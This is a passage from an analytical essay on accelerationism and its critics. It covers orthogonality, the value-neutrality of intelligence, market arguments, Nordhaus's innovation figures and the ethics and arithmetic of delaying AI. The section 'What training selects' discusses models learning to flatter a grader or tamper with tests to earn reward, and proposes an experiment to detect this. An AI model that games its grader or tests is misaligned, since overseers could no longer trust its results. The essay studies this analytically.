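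Those tasks would give a singleton a reason to stay intelligent, but as a means to keeping control, and its final goal could be anything. The comparison with empires is also weak. Empires depended on people who grew old and died, and whose successors wanted different things, whereas a machine can copy its goals exactly. Suppose it keeps five copies, each with a one-in-a-million chance of corruption in any year, and repairs any copy that differs from the majority. At least three copies would have to fail in the same year for the majority to be wrong, and if failures are independent, the chance of that is about one in 100 million billion. Accurate copying removes the main cause of drift in human institutions, though it doesn't solve Taylor's problem of what an old goal means in a new ontology.

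Taylor sees the possibility of a singleton even in Land's writings. He thinks a well-designed government could learn from competition without going through it, much as a scientist learns from an experiment. If one government became good enough at this, outsiders would have little chance of defeating it and its own members would have little to gain by leaving, so Darwinian selection would have a limit.

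A singleton might still have terrible goals, such as the tyranny Verdon fears. Alexander's gardener also requires somebody to work out how to give an AI human values before a less careful developer builds a more powerful one. But the result would depend on who won and what they wanted, which Land denies.

### What training selects

Developers already run a kind of selection on goals whenever they use reinforcement learning. A model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and the training algorithm makes behaviour that scores above average more common, much as the faster-breeding bacteria spread in Fisher's theorem. But in reinforcement learning, unlike in nature, people choose the environment where selection happens.

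A desire to please the grader is one trait that might spread in this way. Researchers could test for it by taking versions of a model from different stages of training and teaching each version that its grader rewards something its users don't want, such as long answers when users prefer short ones. If later versions sided with the grader more often than earlier ones, that would suggest that training favoured reward-seeking.

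Developers who make training more varied without using more computing power may encourage this trait, because seeking reward works in many different environments. For example, a model that makes 10,000 attempts at one task has 10,000 chances to learn a trick that works only there. If it spreads those attempts evenly over 1,000 tasks, it has only ten chances to learn each task's trick, but still has 10,000 chances to learn the habit of working out what the grader rewards.

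Land's supporters can take some encouragement from this. Training does not favour all goals equally, which counts against reading the orthogonality thesis as a claim that intelligence and goals are unrelated in practice. The spread of reward-seeking would also resemble the process Land describes, in which a generally useful means becomes an end. A model might at first attend to the grader to do tasks well, and later do the tasks to get the grader's approval. But a model could also put the grader's criteria first without having its approval as a final goal.

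Wanting to please the grader is also different from wanting intelligence. Pleasing a grader requires intelligence only when there is no easier way. Training will reinforce flattering the grader or tampering with a test if that earns a model full marks, and it may reinforce thinking less if the grader prefers quick answers. Developers who use a different grader will select for something else. All of this fits an ordinary view of intelligence as a means to other goals better than it fits Land's view.

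The evidence gives Land's critics little support either. The weak orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, so evidence about which goals training tends to produce can neither confirm nor refute it. If training does favour reward-seeking, anyone who hoped that models would simply adopt the goals their developers intended has reason to worry. Ordinary training also does not reproduce the situation Land and lumpenspace have in mind, in which machines rewrite their own goals and compete for resources over a long period. A more informative experiment would look for the results that lumpenspace says, in the April essay, would count against the argument, such as self-modifying systems that protect arbitrary goals without drifting towards greater general power.

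### Winning and worth

Even if machines devoted to intelligence did defeat all others, that would not show that intelligence ought to be the only final goal, because of Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". Cancer cells outcompete healthy ones by dividing faster, but this gives us no reason to want more cancer. The example is a little unfair to Land, because a cancer usually dies with its host and he expects intelligence to last, but a cancer that lasted longer would be no better for the patient.

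Land tries to show that intelligence is the only final goal by undermining the alternatives. If love and loyalty are only products of natural selection, he sees no reason to rank them above intelligence. Philosophers call this an evolutionary debunking argument, and Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, think that anyone who wants to give AI good values has to take such arguments seriously. For example, most people feel that their own relatives matter more than strangers. Genes for that feeling would spread whether or not relatives really do matter more, so the strength of the feeling is poor evidence that they do.

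The same reasoning applies to Land's own goal. In the future he predicts, machines would value intelligence because those that didn't had been outcompeted, whether or not intelligence was worth anything. If an origin in selection discredits a parent's love for a child, it discredits the machines' devotion to intelligence just as much.

A follower of Land might answer that somebody has to judge what is worth having, and that the most intelligent mind available is the best judge. That would be true if intelligence included good judgement about ends. But Bostrom uses the word to mean only skill at achieving ends, so the machine on Boracay could be the most intelligent mind in the world even though it would recommend counting sand.

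## The criticism that intelligence is treated as value-neutral

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean only skill at achieving ends. In this sense, a cruel person can use intelligence as well as a kind one. Critics of accelerationism often complain that it treats intelligence as value-neutral, or as favouring no particular ends. They can mean three different things by this.

Some critics agree that intelligence is a neutral tool, like a hammer, but complain that accelerationists never ask who is using it. Others say it was never neutral, because anyone who decides what counts as intelligence, or as a problem for it to solve, has already judged what matters. A third group, mostly philosophers, argues that a system that cannot weigh reasons isn't intelligent, however much it achieves. Nobody can consistently hold all three views, because the first likens intelligence to a tool that can't weigh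 reasons, while the third says intelligence requires weighing them.

### More power for whatever people want

Suppose a health insurer uses AI to look for better ways to run its business. A weak system finds only plan A, which is to carry on as before. A stronger one also finds plans B and C.

| Plan | Profit per customer | Average effect on a customer |
|---|---|---|
| A: carry on as before | $10 | $50 gain |
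| B: catch fraud sooner and cut premiums | $14 | $80 gain |
| C: reject valid claims from people too ill to appeal | $16 | $200 loss |

If the insurer wants to do as much as it can for customers without losing money, the stronger system will choose plan B, which leaves the average customer $30 better off than before. If the insurer wants the highest profit, the same system will choose plan C, which leaves the average customer $250 worse off. The system's ability rises by the same amount in both cases, and its score under Legg and Hutter's formula would also be the same, since whoever sets the task defines the reward.

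The claim that "more intelligence is good" therefore needs a further premise about aims. At the least, the people who get the extra intelligence must do more good than harm with it. Most people want fairly harmless things, but the balance also depends on how quickly the harm grows. Suppose 100 people have access to an AI model. Ninety-nine of them each do 10 units of good with it, and one criminal does 100 units of harm, for a net benefit of 890. A better model doubles the good but multiplies the harm by ten, because it lets the criminal attack many victims at once. The net benefit still rises slightly, to 980. After a second improvement of the same size, with everyone's aims unchanged, the good is 3,960 and the harm is 10,000.

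Technologies have often increased people's power to do both good and harm. Nielsen (2024) writes that a deeper understanding of the world gives people more power "to both improve and damage the world", and counts genetic engineering and nanotechnology among the examples. The Green Revolution, which Andreessen uses as an example, is another. It depended on cheap nitrogen fertiliser made by a process that the chemist Fritz Haber developed, and Germany used the same process to make explosives in the First World War. For reasons like this, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to speed up some technologies much more than others.

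The objection is strongest against Andreessen's version, in which intelligence is valuable for what it does for people. As evidence that it benefits them, he says that smart societies do better than others on nearly every measure. This suggests that people have used intelligence fairly well so far, at least for the members of those societies, though the peoples they conquered might judge them by different measures. The e/acc founders face the same difficulty when they appeal to the growth of civilisation, since a larger civilisation can also be crueller. Land avoids it because he denies that there are any values independent of intelligence by which to judge its use.

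### Intelligence as a term of praise

Philosophers call a concept "thick" if it both describes and evaluates. "Open-minded", for instance, describes how somebody treats new evidence and also expresses approval. In *Making Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2022) argue that "intelligent" is thick too. To call somebody intelligent is to say they have certain abilities and to praise them for it, so anyone who designs an intelligence test has to decide which abilities deserve the praise.

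Suppose one AI system scores 90 for coding and 50 for teaching, while another scores 60 and 75. The first leads by 77 to 65 if coding makes up two-thirds of the total, but the second leads by 70 to 63 if teaching does. No fact about the systems determines the weights. The choice of tasks can matter a lot in practice too. In Epoch AI's tests, two models that were roughly level on its index of benchmarks were 17 points apart on its staff's own work.

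Psychologists have tried to avoid the choice with statistics. People who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others, and Charles Spearman estimated a hidden factor, *g*, to explain this. Some researchers propose to study *g* and leave the word "intelligence" to everyday use. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li reply that *g* covers only the most general level of ability, and that researchers still disagree about how to divide the narrower abilities beneath it. Researchers also judge a test by whether it predicts results such as success at school or work, and they have to decide which results matter enough to predict.

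The choice can reinforce itself, because developers build models to do well on popular benchmarks. If the industry measures intelligence mainly by coding and mathematics, its models will keep improving at coding and mathematics. Accelerationists who speed up this process without asking what the benchmarks measure will get more of whatever abilities the benchmarks happen to test.

This criticism is compatible with intelligence being real and worth having. Health is also a thick concept, as Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li point out, and doctors can still set broken legs. But a doctor can explain what is bad about a broken leg, and accelerationists should likewise explain which abilities they want more of and why.

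*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) extends the criticism to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accuse researchers of presenting a goal as purely technical when it contains social and ethical choices, and give Legg and Hutter's "universal intelligence" as an example. Leike and Hutter proved that this measure's ranking of agents depends on which programming language it uses, which partly supports the criticism. But an arbitrary choice isn't necessarily an ethical one, and the choice of programming language doesn't obviously affect anyone's interests.

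OpenAI's definition of AGI is a better example. It describes systems that outperform humans at most "economically valuable work", which leaves out unpaid work such as caring for a parent at home. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also cite reports that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed AGI would arrive when OpenAI's systems could earn at least $100 billion in profits. A system could meet that standard by selling more advertising, even if its abilities stayed the same.

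They use the term "generality debt" for the habit of relying on a tool's flexibility to put off decisions about what it is for. The phrase "universal problem solver" is a good example, because it lets Andreessen avoid saying which problems AI should solve first. Generality also makes testing harder. An engineer can test a lift with the heaviest load it will have to carry, but no such test exists for a product advertised for everything.

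An accelerationist could answer that nobody listed the uses of electricity in advance either, and people found good ones. General-purpose AI models have proved theorems and designed proteins, so a general goal can produce useful research. But electricity's uses depended on who could pay for a connection. In the United States, power companies left most farms without electricity until the government lent money for rural lines in the 1930s.

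Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that a better definition of AGI might avoid some of these faults. They still prefer many specific goals to one general goal, but if the field must have a single goal, they propose benefiting people. Andreessen would say that he already has that goal. However, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want people to decide what benefits them through democratic discussion, while he favours leaving that to markets.

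### What counts as a problem

The writer Evgeny Morozov made a related complaint about Silicon Valley in his 2013 book *To Save Everything, Click Here*. He uses "solutionism" to mean recasting a complicated social situation as a neat problem with a computable answer, without first asking whether it is a problem or what sort. One of his examples is an experimental kitchen bin with a camera in the lid, which photographed what people threw away and posted the pictures on Facebook so that friends could see who was failing to recycle. The designers had assumed that people recycle too little because nobody is watching. Someone else might have blamed manufacturers for using too much packaging, or thought that people should recycle because they care about it, not out of fear of embarrassment.

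In his manifesto, for example, Andreessen writes, "We had a problem of isolation, so we invented the Internet." The internet solved the problem of talking to a friend abroad. But isolation can also mean having no friends nearby, and it isn't obvious that people with phones are less isolated in that sense than their grandparents were. By describing isolation as a lack of communication, Andreessen chooses the version of the problem that technology can solve.

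Morozov's criticism has less force against other items on the same list, such as starvation and cold, which almost everyone considers problems. His criticism also overlaps with Rittel and Webber's point about motorways, that describing the problem already favours one group. Morozov adds that some apparent defects may be worth keeping. A city that made it physically impossible to break the law would have less crime, but its citizens could no longer protest by breaking an unjust law.

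Cave (2020) raises a similar worry in *The Problem with Intelligence*. He notes that Hassabis's plan for AI extends to climate change, and suggests that such a promise may weaken people's motivation to consume less. It could, but this would be a good objection only if AI failed to deliver or delivered too late. If AI helped to provide enough cheap clean power in time, people would have lost little by waiting for it.

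The accelerationists' opponents face this criticism too. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) criticises people who multiply tiny chances of disaster by enormous future populations. It argues that these calculations look neutral but draw attention away from present harms and from questions that voters should settle.

### Cave's history of intelligence

Most of Cave's paper is about how people have used the idea of intelligence to justify power. Aristotle argued that those who were best at reasoning should rule, and that people who lacked reason were slaves by nature. For most of the next two thousand years, Europeans gave more weight to piety and inherited rank. Aristotle's argument became popular again when colonial powers needed to justify governing people without their consent.

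Science then seemed to offer a way to measure intelligence. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", published a book in 1869 arguing that people inherit the mental ability that determines their success in life. In 1905 the French psychologist Alfred Binet devised a test to find children who needed special teaching. American psychologists, several of them eugenicists, adapted it to rank everybody. They tested 1.75 million army recruits during the First World War, and one of the psychologists, Carl Brigham, used the results to rank races by intelligence. His work contributed to much stricter immigration laws. After the laws were in force, Brigham admitted that his analysis was baseless.

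Cave thinks this history encourages people to overrate intelligence, though he does not claim that it discredits intelligence testing as a whole or that people should stop using the word. In 2014 Stephen Hawking and three other scientists wrote that everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence. Cave objects that even mainstream intelligence researchers say their tests miss creativity, wisdom, leadership and altruism. Andreessen's statement that intelligence is "the ultimate engine of progress" is open to the same objection. If he means the ability that tests measure, the claim leaves out much of what progress requires, and if he means every human talent, we can infer little from it about what more computing power will bring.

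Andreessen does not rank human groups in the manifesto. He calls intelligence the birthright of humanity and says that technology doesn't care about anybody's race, religion or gender. The inference Cave traces from greater intelligence to a right to rule is a bigger problem for Land. Cave notes that an elite that justifies its position by its intelligence would have to give way to powerful AI or give up that justification. Land accepts giving way. Andreessen insists that people will always be the masters of technology, so he must think something other than intelligence entitles them to be, but he never says what.

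### The charge of eugenics

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make the historical criticism more directly. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping beliefs that they find among the people building AGI: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human beings, and longtermists give great weight to the distant future. In a paper introduced by *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute DAIR, they argue that the values behind AGI come from the Anglo-American eugenics movement. Early eugenicists tried to improve the population by controlling who had children. Gebru and Torres regard transhumanism as a second wave of eugenics that hopes to improve people by altering them directly. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised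 the word "transhumanism", was also president of Britain's Eugenics Society.

Accelerationism isn't one of the seven TESCREAL ideologies, but Andreessen called himself a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile for a while, according to *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (Torres, 2023).

Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, grants that the term identifies some shared assumptions, such as that AI will shape the future and that minds need not be human. Brennan compares this to a medieval peasant noticing that Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections. But Torres, Brennan argues, often writes as though anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs holds them all. Andreessen thinks that delaying AI will kill people, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Gebru and Torres group with him, wants to halt AI research because he expects it to kill everyone. Brennan adds that many disabled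 people and premature babies depend on the technological progress that Torres has proposed to slow or stop.

The bundle also fits accelerationism badly. Boucher and McAvan (2026), in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, still use the term for technology leaders' outlook, and identify its core as effective altruism combined with longtermism. But writers in those movements have done much to publicise the idea of existential risk, which Andreessen names in his manifesto as part of a "demoralization campaign".

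An idea's origins are also poor evidence against it. Ronald Fisher, whose theorem the e/acc founders misapply, was a committed eugenicist, but the theorem is still correct. The worst features of eugenics were forced sterilisation and the treatment of whole races and classes as inferior. A writer who proposes either today deserves the criticism whatever the history, but a company that sells coding software does neither. The criticism therefore fits Land's sympathetic posts about racial differences in intelligence, but not the general wish for more capable machines.

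### Intelligence and reasons

The Iranian philosopher Reza Negarestani criticises Land on different grounds in Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025). He argues that intelligence depends on norms, meaning standards by which a thinker can be right or wrong.

For Negarestani, a mind is rational because it can give reasons, answer objections and revise its own standards. A thermometer and a nurse can both indicate that a patient has a fever. If the thermometer is faulty, someone has to notice and replace it. The nurse, however, is committed to what she says. She has to accept what follows from it, for instance that the patient shouldn't go home yet, and if a colleague points out that he has just had a hot bath, she ought to measure again. She can even conclude that the hospital's definition of a fever is wrong and argue for a better one. Rationality also relies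 on other people, because even an honest thinker makes mistakes that only a critic will catch.

Negarestani thinks a machine that could take part in giving and answering reasons would have the same standing as a person, and people would then have no right to treat it as a tool. If a machine lacks that ability, he thinks, calling it superintelligent only gives it an honorific title.

His main charge against Land is that "selection is not justification". If a sieve lets through only small balls, and all the small balls happen to be green, then only green balls will get through, but the sieve selects *for* size, not colour. Likewise, the survival of certain firms and machines doesn't show that the market was selecting for intelligence, let alone that they deserved to survive. Negarestani makes the same point about prices, each of which is "a signal, not a reason". High rents show that flats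 are scarce, but not whether the city should build more or whether the tenants who had to leave should have been able to stay.

Negarestani also attacks Land's argument about Pythia, a superintelligent machine that Land names after the priestess of the oracle at Delphi. Land reasons that if we need Pythia to get everything we want, then Pythia is what we really want. Negarestani answers that he needs oxygen to write, but it doesn't follow that he really wants oxygen and not writing.

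According to the Triple Ampersand essay, Vincent Lê defended Land in 2019 by calling Negarestani's view a dogmatic humanism that mistakes the habits of human conversation for the laws of thought. On Lê's account, a more intelligent successor would expose our mistakes better than any debate could, and "only time will tell" which ideas are sound. Land could add that norms are themselves products of selection. Scientists adopted controlled experiments because doctors who relied on them cured more patients, not because someone won an abstract argument about them.

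This is partly right, since people who would have gone on agreeing with each other often learn from events that they were wrong. But somebody still has to decide what the result shows. When patients in a trial die, doctors have to work out whether the drug killed them, the dose was wrong or the patients were sicker to begin with. Negarestani adds that anyone who says "only time will tell" is giving a reason for ignoring reasons.

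His argument refutes the claim that whatever wins is right, but it doesn't show that machines without norms will lose. *A Darkness unto Itself*, published on the same site, accepts this distinction. It keeps the ability to justify and revise commitments as the test of a rational agent, but no longer expects AI to develop that ability, because current systems are getting better at acting without it. The machines that replace us in Land's forecast would not count as intelligent in Negarestani's sense, but that is little reassurance to anyone worried about the forecast.

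Negarestani also says that intelligence which nobody can make intelligible isn't intelligence. His argument seems to need only that results be open to correction. Requiring people to understand every result would exclude too much, such as Claude's 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is too long for anyone to follow but is still open to correction because Lean checks every step.

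His complaint about how Land argues partly applies to Andreessen too. Land treats objections as symptoms of a frightened species defending itself, so he never has to answer them. Andreessen praises free inquiry, but he writes that his opponents suffer from "ressentiment", a resentment that gives people mistaken values. Some of them may, but a resentful regulator could still be right about a particular reactor, and the only way to find out is to examine the regulator's reasons.

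### The market reply

Accelerationists answer most of these critics by arguing that nobody has to decide what intelligence is for, because buyers decide for themselves. Andreessen makes this case in several parts of the manifesto. A sale takes place only if both sides expect to gain from it. Sellers don't have to be kind, since, as Adam Smith observed, the butcher and the baker provide our dinner out of self-interest. Andreessen also borrows the economist David Friedman's point that people do things for others out of love, for money or because someone forces them to. Love doesn't extend to millions of strangers, and Andreessen thinks that force has failed wherever governments tried it, which leaves money as the remaining motive.

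On this view, the premise about aims is that people generally know what they want and that competition makes companies provide it. An insurer that adopts plan C will lose customers to one that adopts plan B. A company that misunderstands recycling will be left with bins it can't sell. Markets also fund the basic research, welfare and defence that Andreessen accepts a society needs. Finally, he argues that the companies that build AI won't keep most of the benefit. He calculates that if a technology's creators capture 2 per cent of its value and everyone else gets 98 per cent, innovation is philanthropic by a ratio of 50 to 1.

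This is a good reply to anyone who wants a committee to decide which problems matter. Committees make mistakes too, and a customer can leave a bad shop more easily than a citizen can leave a bad policy. Land can't use the reply, because he denies that markets exist to serve what people want. The reply works only when customers can tell what they are getting. People find out how an insurer treats the seriously ill when they become seriously ill, and by then it is too late to switch. A more capable AI could also help sellers shape what their customers want, and then the customers would no longer be the only ones supplying the goals.

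### What Nordhaus measured

Nordhaus published his estimate in 2004, in a study of American businesses outside farming between 1948 and 2001. He compared the growth in their productivity with the extra profits that firms earned from innovation before rivals caught up. He estimated that innovators kept 2.2 per cent of the total benefit. They keep so little because they capture about 7 per cent of the value at first, and their advantage then shrinks by about a fifth each year.

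Suppose an invention saves $100 a year. The inventor keeps $7 of that in the first year, and the amount falls by 20 per cent each year after that. After 15 years, the inventor has received about $34 of the $1,500 saved, or just over 2 per cent. Nordhaus discounts later years instead of stopping at a fixed date, but the principle is the same. Most of the rest reaches customers as lower prices.

The finding counts against the common idea that inventors keep most of the gains from technology. But it is an average over half a century of innovations, many of which were easy to copy. A company whose AI models nobody else could match might keep its lead for longer. If its advantage shrank by only 5 per cent a year, its share of the gains over 15 years would be about 5 per cent. Even 2 per cent of a very large sum is a fortune, and the estimate does not measure how the other 98 per cent is divided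 among everyone else.

The figure also doesn't clearly support leaving innovation to the market. *How Schumpeterian Profits Create a Virtuous Cycle of Innovation*, from the Washington think tank ITIF, cites it to argue that consumers are "the biggest winners" from risky investment, and that governments should therefore tolerate high profits. But if innovators receive so little of the value they create, many inventions worth far more than they cost will never be profitable enough to make. Economists usually treat that as a reason for public funding of research.

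Andreessen's largest mistake is to treat the 98 per cent as the whole effect on society. Nordhaus was dividing up the gains in measured productivity, which leaves out much of what matters to people. In the 1920s, for example, American companies began adding lead to petrol to make engines run more smoothly. Drivers and companies both benefited, but children near busy roads breathed in the lead, which damages the brain and lowers intelligence. The children had no part in the sales, and prices did not include the harm to them. Nordhaus knows this kind of problem well, since he won a Nobel prize for adding the costs of climate change to models of economic growth.

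Markets also meet wants only when people can pay for them. A drug called eflornithine cures sleeping sickness, a disease that kills poor people in rural Africa. Its manufacturer stopped producing it for them in the 1990s because the drug made too little money. In 2000 other companies launched the same compound in the United States as a cream for removing facial hair. Patients in Africa got a secure supply only after the World Health Organization and Médecins Sans Frontières pressed for one. Andreessen's answer to poverty is that technology makes everything cheaper, so that a president and a homeless man drink the same Coke and could use the same chatbot. This is true of many products once they exist, but what companies invent still depends on who can pay.

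People who haven't been born can't buy anything. Their interests still count a little, because investors who plan to sell a forest in 30 years care what its buyers will want. But at an interest rate of 5 per cent, a loss of $1 million a century from now is worth less than $8,000 today, and a loss in two centuries is worth about $58.

Governments neglect foreigners and future generations too, so none of these examples shows that planners would do better than markets. Governments eventually banned lead from petrol and left refiners to find other ways of stopping engine knock. The market was good at finding a substitute, but people first had to decide, by argument and by law, that children's brains mattered more than cheaper fuel.

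### Andreessen's list of virtues

Many of the values in the manifesto's "Technological Values" section don't specify which aims to pursue, so they can't supply the missing premise. Andreessen praises ambition, aggression, persistence, relentlessness, courage, competence and a willingness to take risks. Philosophers sometimes call such qualities executive virtues, because they help people carry out whatever they have decided to do, whether it is good or bad.

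One of Andreessen's own sources shows that praising courage and strength settles little about what a person will support. He adapts a passage from "a manifesto of a different time and place", the 1909 Futurist manifesto by the Italian poet Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, whom he names as one of his patron saints. Marinetti called poetry a violent attack on unknown forces, and Andreessen replaces poetry with technology. The 1909 text also praises courage, energy and struggle, and glorifies war as the only thing that cleanses the world. Andreessen shares the enthusiasm for strength but does not glorify war, and his support for liberal democracy and for making everyone rich separates him from Marinetti.

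Andreessen's list does contain some values that rule out bad aims, such as truth, free speech and generosity. He also wants "flourishing through excellence", an idea he takes from the ancient Greeks. For Aristotle, however, excellence included justice, moderation and the practical wisdom to judge which ends are worth pursuing. Andreessen lists none of these three. His argument most needs practical wisdom, because it is a kind of intelligence that isn't neutral about ends.

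The manifesto also doesn't say what should happen when its values conflict. The insurer's managers could carry out plan C with ambition, persistence and courage. Honesty and generosity would rule it out only if the managers put them ahead of another $2 of profit per customer.

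## Whether delaying AI costs lives

Andreessen treats one value, saving lives, as urgent enough to make delaying AI a crime. He writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and he calls it "a form of murder" when people die because someone prevented the AI that could have saved them.

The charge that delaying AI amounts to killing people rests on the factual claim that slower development means more deaths. Whether it does depends on how many people AI would save and how many it might kill. The charge also makes the moral claim that holding back a means of rescue is as bad as killing.

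### Killing and failing to save

The philosopher James Rachels argued in 1975 that killing is no worse in itself than letting die. In his example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. Jones plans to do the same to his own cousin, but the boy slips, hits his head and sinks, and Jones just watches. Jones seems as bad as Smith. Philippa Foot gave a case that points the other way. A driver hurrying to save five people from the tide may leave one person elsewhere to die, but may not run over someone who is lying in the road.

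Regulators who delay AI stop others from rescuing people, which is different from merely failing to rescue them. This helps Andreessen's case, because tying up a lifeguard while a swimmer drowns is close to killing. But if the lifeguard's boat seems to have a faulty engine that might explode among the other swimmers, someone who holds it back for repairs is not a murderer, even if the engine turns out to have been fine.

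Drug regulators often face this kind of choice. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide until the company supplied more evidence. The drug was already on sale in Europe, where it caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Delaying a safe and effective heart drug in the same way would have led to deaths, and Kelsey could not know in advance whether her caution would prevent harm or cause it.

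Andreessen's charge of murder may also apply too widely. If it is murder to leave people without a technology that would have saved them, then an investor who funds a photo-sharing app instead of a malaria vaccine is guilty too. Andreessen could answer that a regulator who delays AI acts, while the investor only fails to act. But that answer relies on the difference between killing and letting die, which would make a company whose AI killed people more to blame than a government that delayed a cure.

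People who judge actions only by their results reject the difference, so they compare only the number of deaths on each side. Others can accept that people will die because of delay and still favour it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, but he still argues for slowing down.

### The break-even calculation

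About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or 0.7 per cent. Suppose AI will prevent some share of these deaths as soon as it arrives, but might also kill everyone. For people now alive, a year's delay breaks even when

$$\Delta p = f \times \frac{60\ \text{million}}{8.2\ \text{billion}} \approx f \times 0.7\%$$

where Δp is the amount by which the delay lowers the risk of extinction, and f is the share of deaths that AI would prevent.

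If AI would end all deaths (f = 1), a one-year delay has to lower the risk by about 0.7 percentage points to break even. A delay that cut the risk from 5 to 4 per cent would save 82 million lives on average and lose 60 million. If AI would prevent a tenth of deaths, the delay would lose 6 million lives and break even if it lowered the risk by about 0.07 points.

The smaller share is more realistic for the early years, since cures need trials and some deaths have causes that no medicine can remove. Slow trials reduce the harm from delay less than they might seem to, because if AI starts work a year late, each cure still tends to arrive a year late, unless hospitals use the extra year to get ready to test cures faster.

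Counting years of life instead of deaths lowers the break-even point again, because most people who die are old. If each person saved gains ten years, while the average person alive has 40 years left, the break-even point for preventing a tenth of deaths falls to about 0.02 percentage points. This adjustment no longer applies if AI also reverses ageing, since everyone it saved could then live for centuries.

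Nobody can measure a change of 0.07 percentage points in the risk of extinction, so the calculation can't settle whether to wait. But it shows what each side has to believe. Anyone who puts the whole risk below 0.07 per cent can't justify a year's delay this way, because waiting can't remove more risk than there is. Even if AI would end all deaths, someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent need only believe that a year's work would remove about a fourteenth of it.

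Delaying AI without making it safer loses lives for no benefit. Amodei thinks slowing AI made little sense in 2023 because researchers would have learned too little from the weak models of the time. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn far more from today's models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if they used it to work on safety. His case depends on researchers using the time that way, and a government can enforce a delay more easily than it can make the research succeed.

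### Whose lives count

People differ widely from the average. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) puts the yearly chance of death for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries at 0.05 to 0.08 per cent. If AI would end all deaths and these people cared only about their own survival, they should accept a year's delay if it cut the risk of extinction by at least that many percentage points. An 80-year-old in one of these countries, with about a 5 per cent chance of dying within the year, should accept the delay only if it cut the risk by at least about 5 points. Bostrom infers that a policy which gives extra weight to the worst-off should usually move faster, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and more to gain.

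This inference assumes that the worst-off will get the benefits. If AI's cures reached only people who could pay for them, everyone would bear the risk of extinction, but only those people would have a better chance of living. Everyone else would gain from any delay that made AI even slightly safer. African patients had to wait years for a secure supply of eflornithine, so this worry is not just theoretical.

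Counting future generations changes the result much more, because extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent later generations from being born. Roughly 100 billion people have ever lived. If as many would live after us without extinction, and each counts as much as a person alive today, the break-even figure for ending all deaths falls from 0.7 to about 0.06 percentage points.

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom extended this reasoning to settling the universe. He argued that every second of delay wastes starlight that could support enormous numbers of happy lives, a point that might appeal to Andreessen. But stars will shine for billions of years. If a civilisation could use them for one billion years, a delay of 10 million years would waste 1 per cent of the total, the same average loss as a 1-percentage-point rise in the risk of extinction. Bostrom concluded that anyone who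 wants to maximise total happiness should put safety far ahead of speed.

Few people hold the pure form of that view, which treats failing to create a happy person as a loss comparable to a death. Bostrom accepted in 2003 that speed matters more to someone who cares only about people who already exist. *Superintelligence 27*, a summary of part of his 2014 book, includes the same point.

### When to launch

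*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* examines how the timing of superintelligence would affect people who are already alive. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, because everyone now alive will die anyway without a breakthrough. He prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, which critics of AI often use.

He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. People now have about 40 years left on average. If AI kept everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises average life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, so x can be as high as 97 per cent. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be about 33 per cent.

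The 97 per cent figure is arithmetically correct but isn't a sensible limit for policy, because it depends on counting a small chance of an immensely long life as ample compensation for almost certain death. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately, and in his later models, extra years become gradually less valuable.

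People can also wait, which the choice between now and never leaves out. If safety research steadily lowers the risk, the best time to launch is

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\,\ln\frac{p_0\,(m_0 + r)}{m_0 - m_1}$$

- t* is the delay in years. If the formula gives a negative number, the best delay is zero.
- p₀ is the risk of extinction from launching today.
- r is the rate at which research lowers that risk. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, r is about 0.105.
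- m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch.
- m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch, which Bostrom sets at 1 in 1,400.

Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5 per cent because a constant annual death rate of 1 in 40 gives people an average of 40 more years. The actual death rate is 0.7 per cent now and will rise as the people alive today age, so 2.5 per cent is more than three times too high for the first years of waiting. The table applies his formula to both rates, with the risk falling by a tenth each year.

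| Risk of extinction if launched today | Best delay at a 2.5% death rate | Best delay at today's 0.73% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None |
| 10% | None | 5 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 12 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 20 years |

The waits in the last column are somewhat too long, because the calculation keeps the death rate at today's level. Even so, Bostrom's finding that the best delays are usually modest depends heavily on an assumption that overstates how much people lose by waiting. Other assumptions matter too. If people value each year 3 per cent less than the year before it, the 8-month delay becomes more than two and a half years. If life after a successful launch would be much better as well as longer, the best delay gets shorter.

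In a more detailed model, Bostrom lets the speed of safety research vary. He expects researchers to learn fastest when they have a system capable of superintelligence but haven't yet released it widely, because they can then test that system directly. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to hurry towards that point and then pause for months or a few years, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Accelerationists can welcome the advice to hurry, but the pause requires the leading developer to stop just when it has the most to gain from continuing.

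### Jones on growth and extinction

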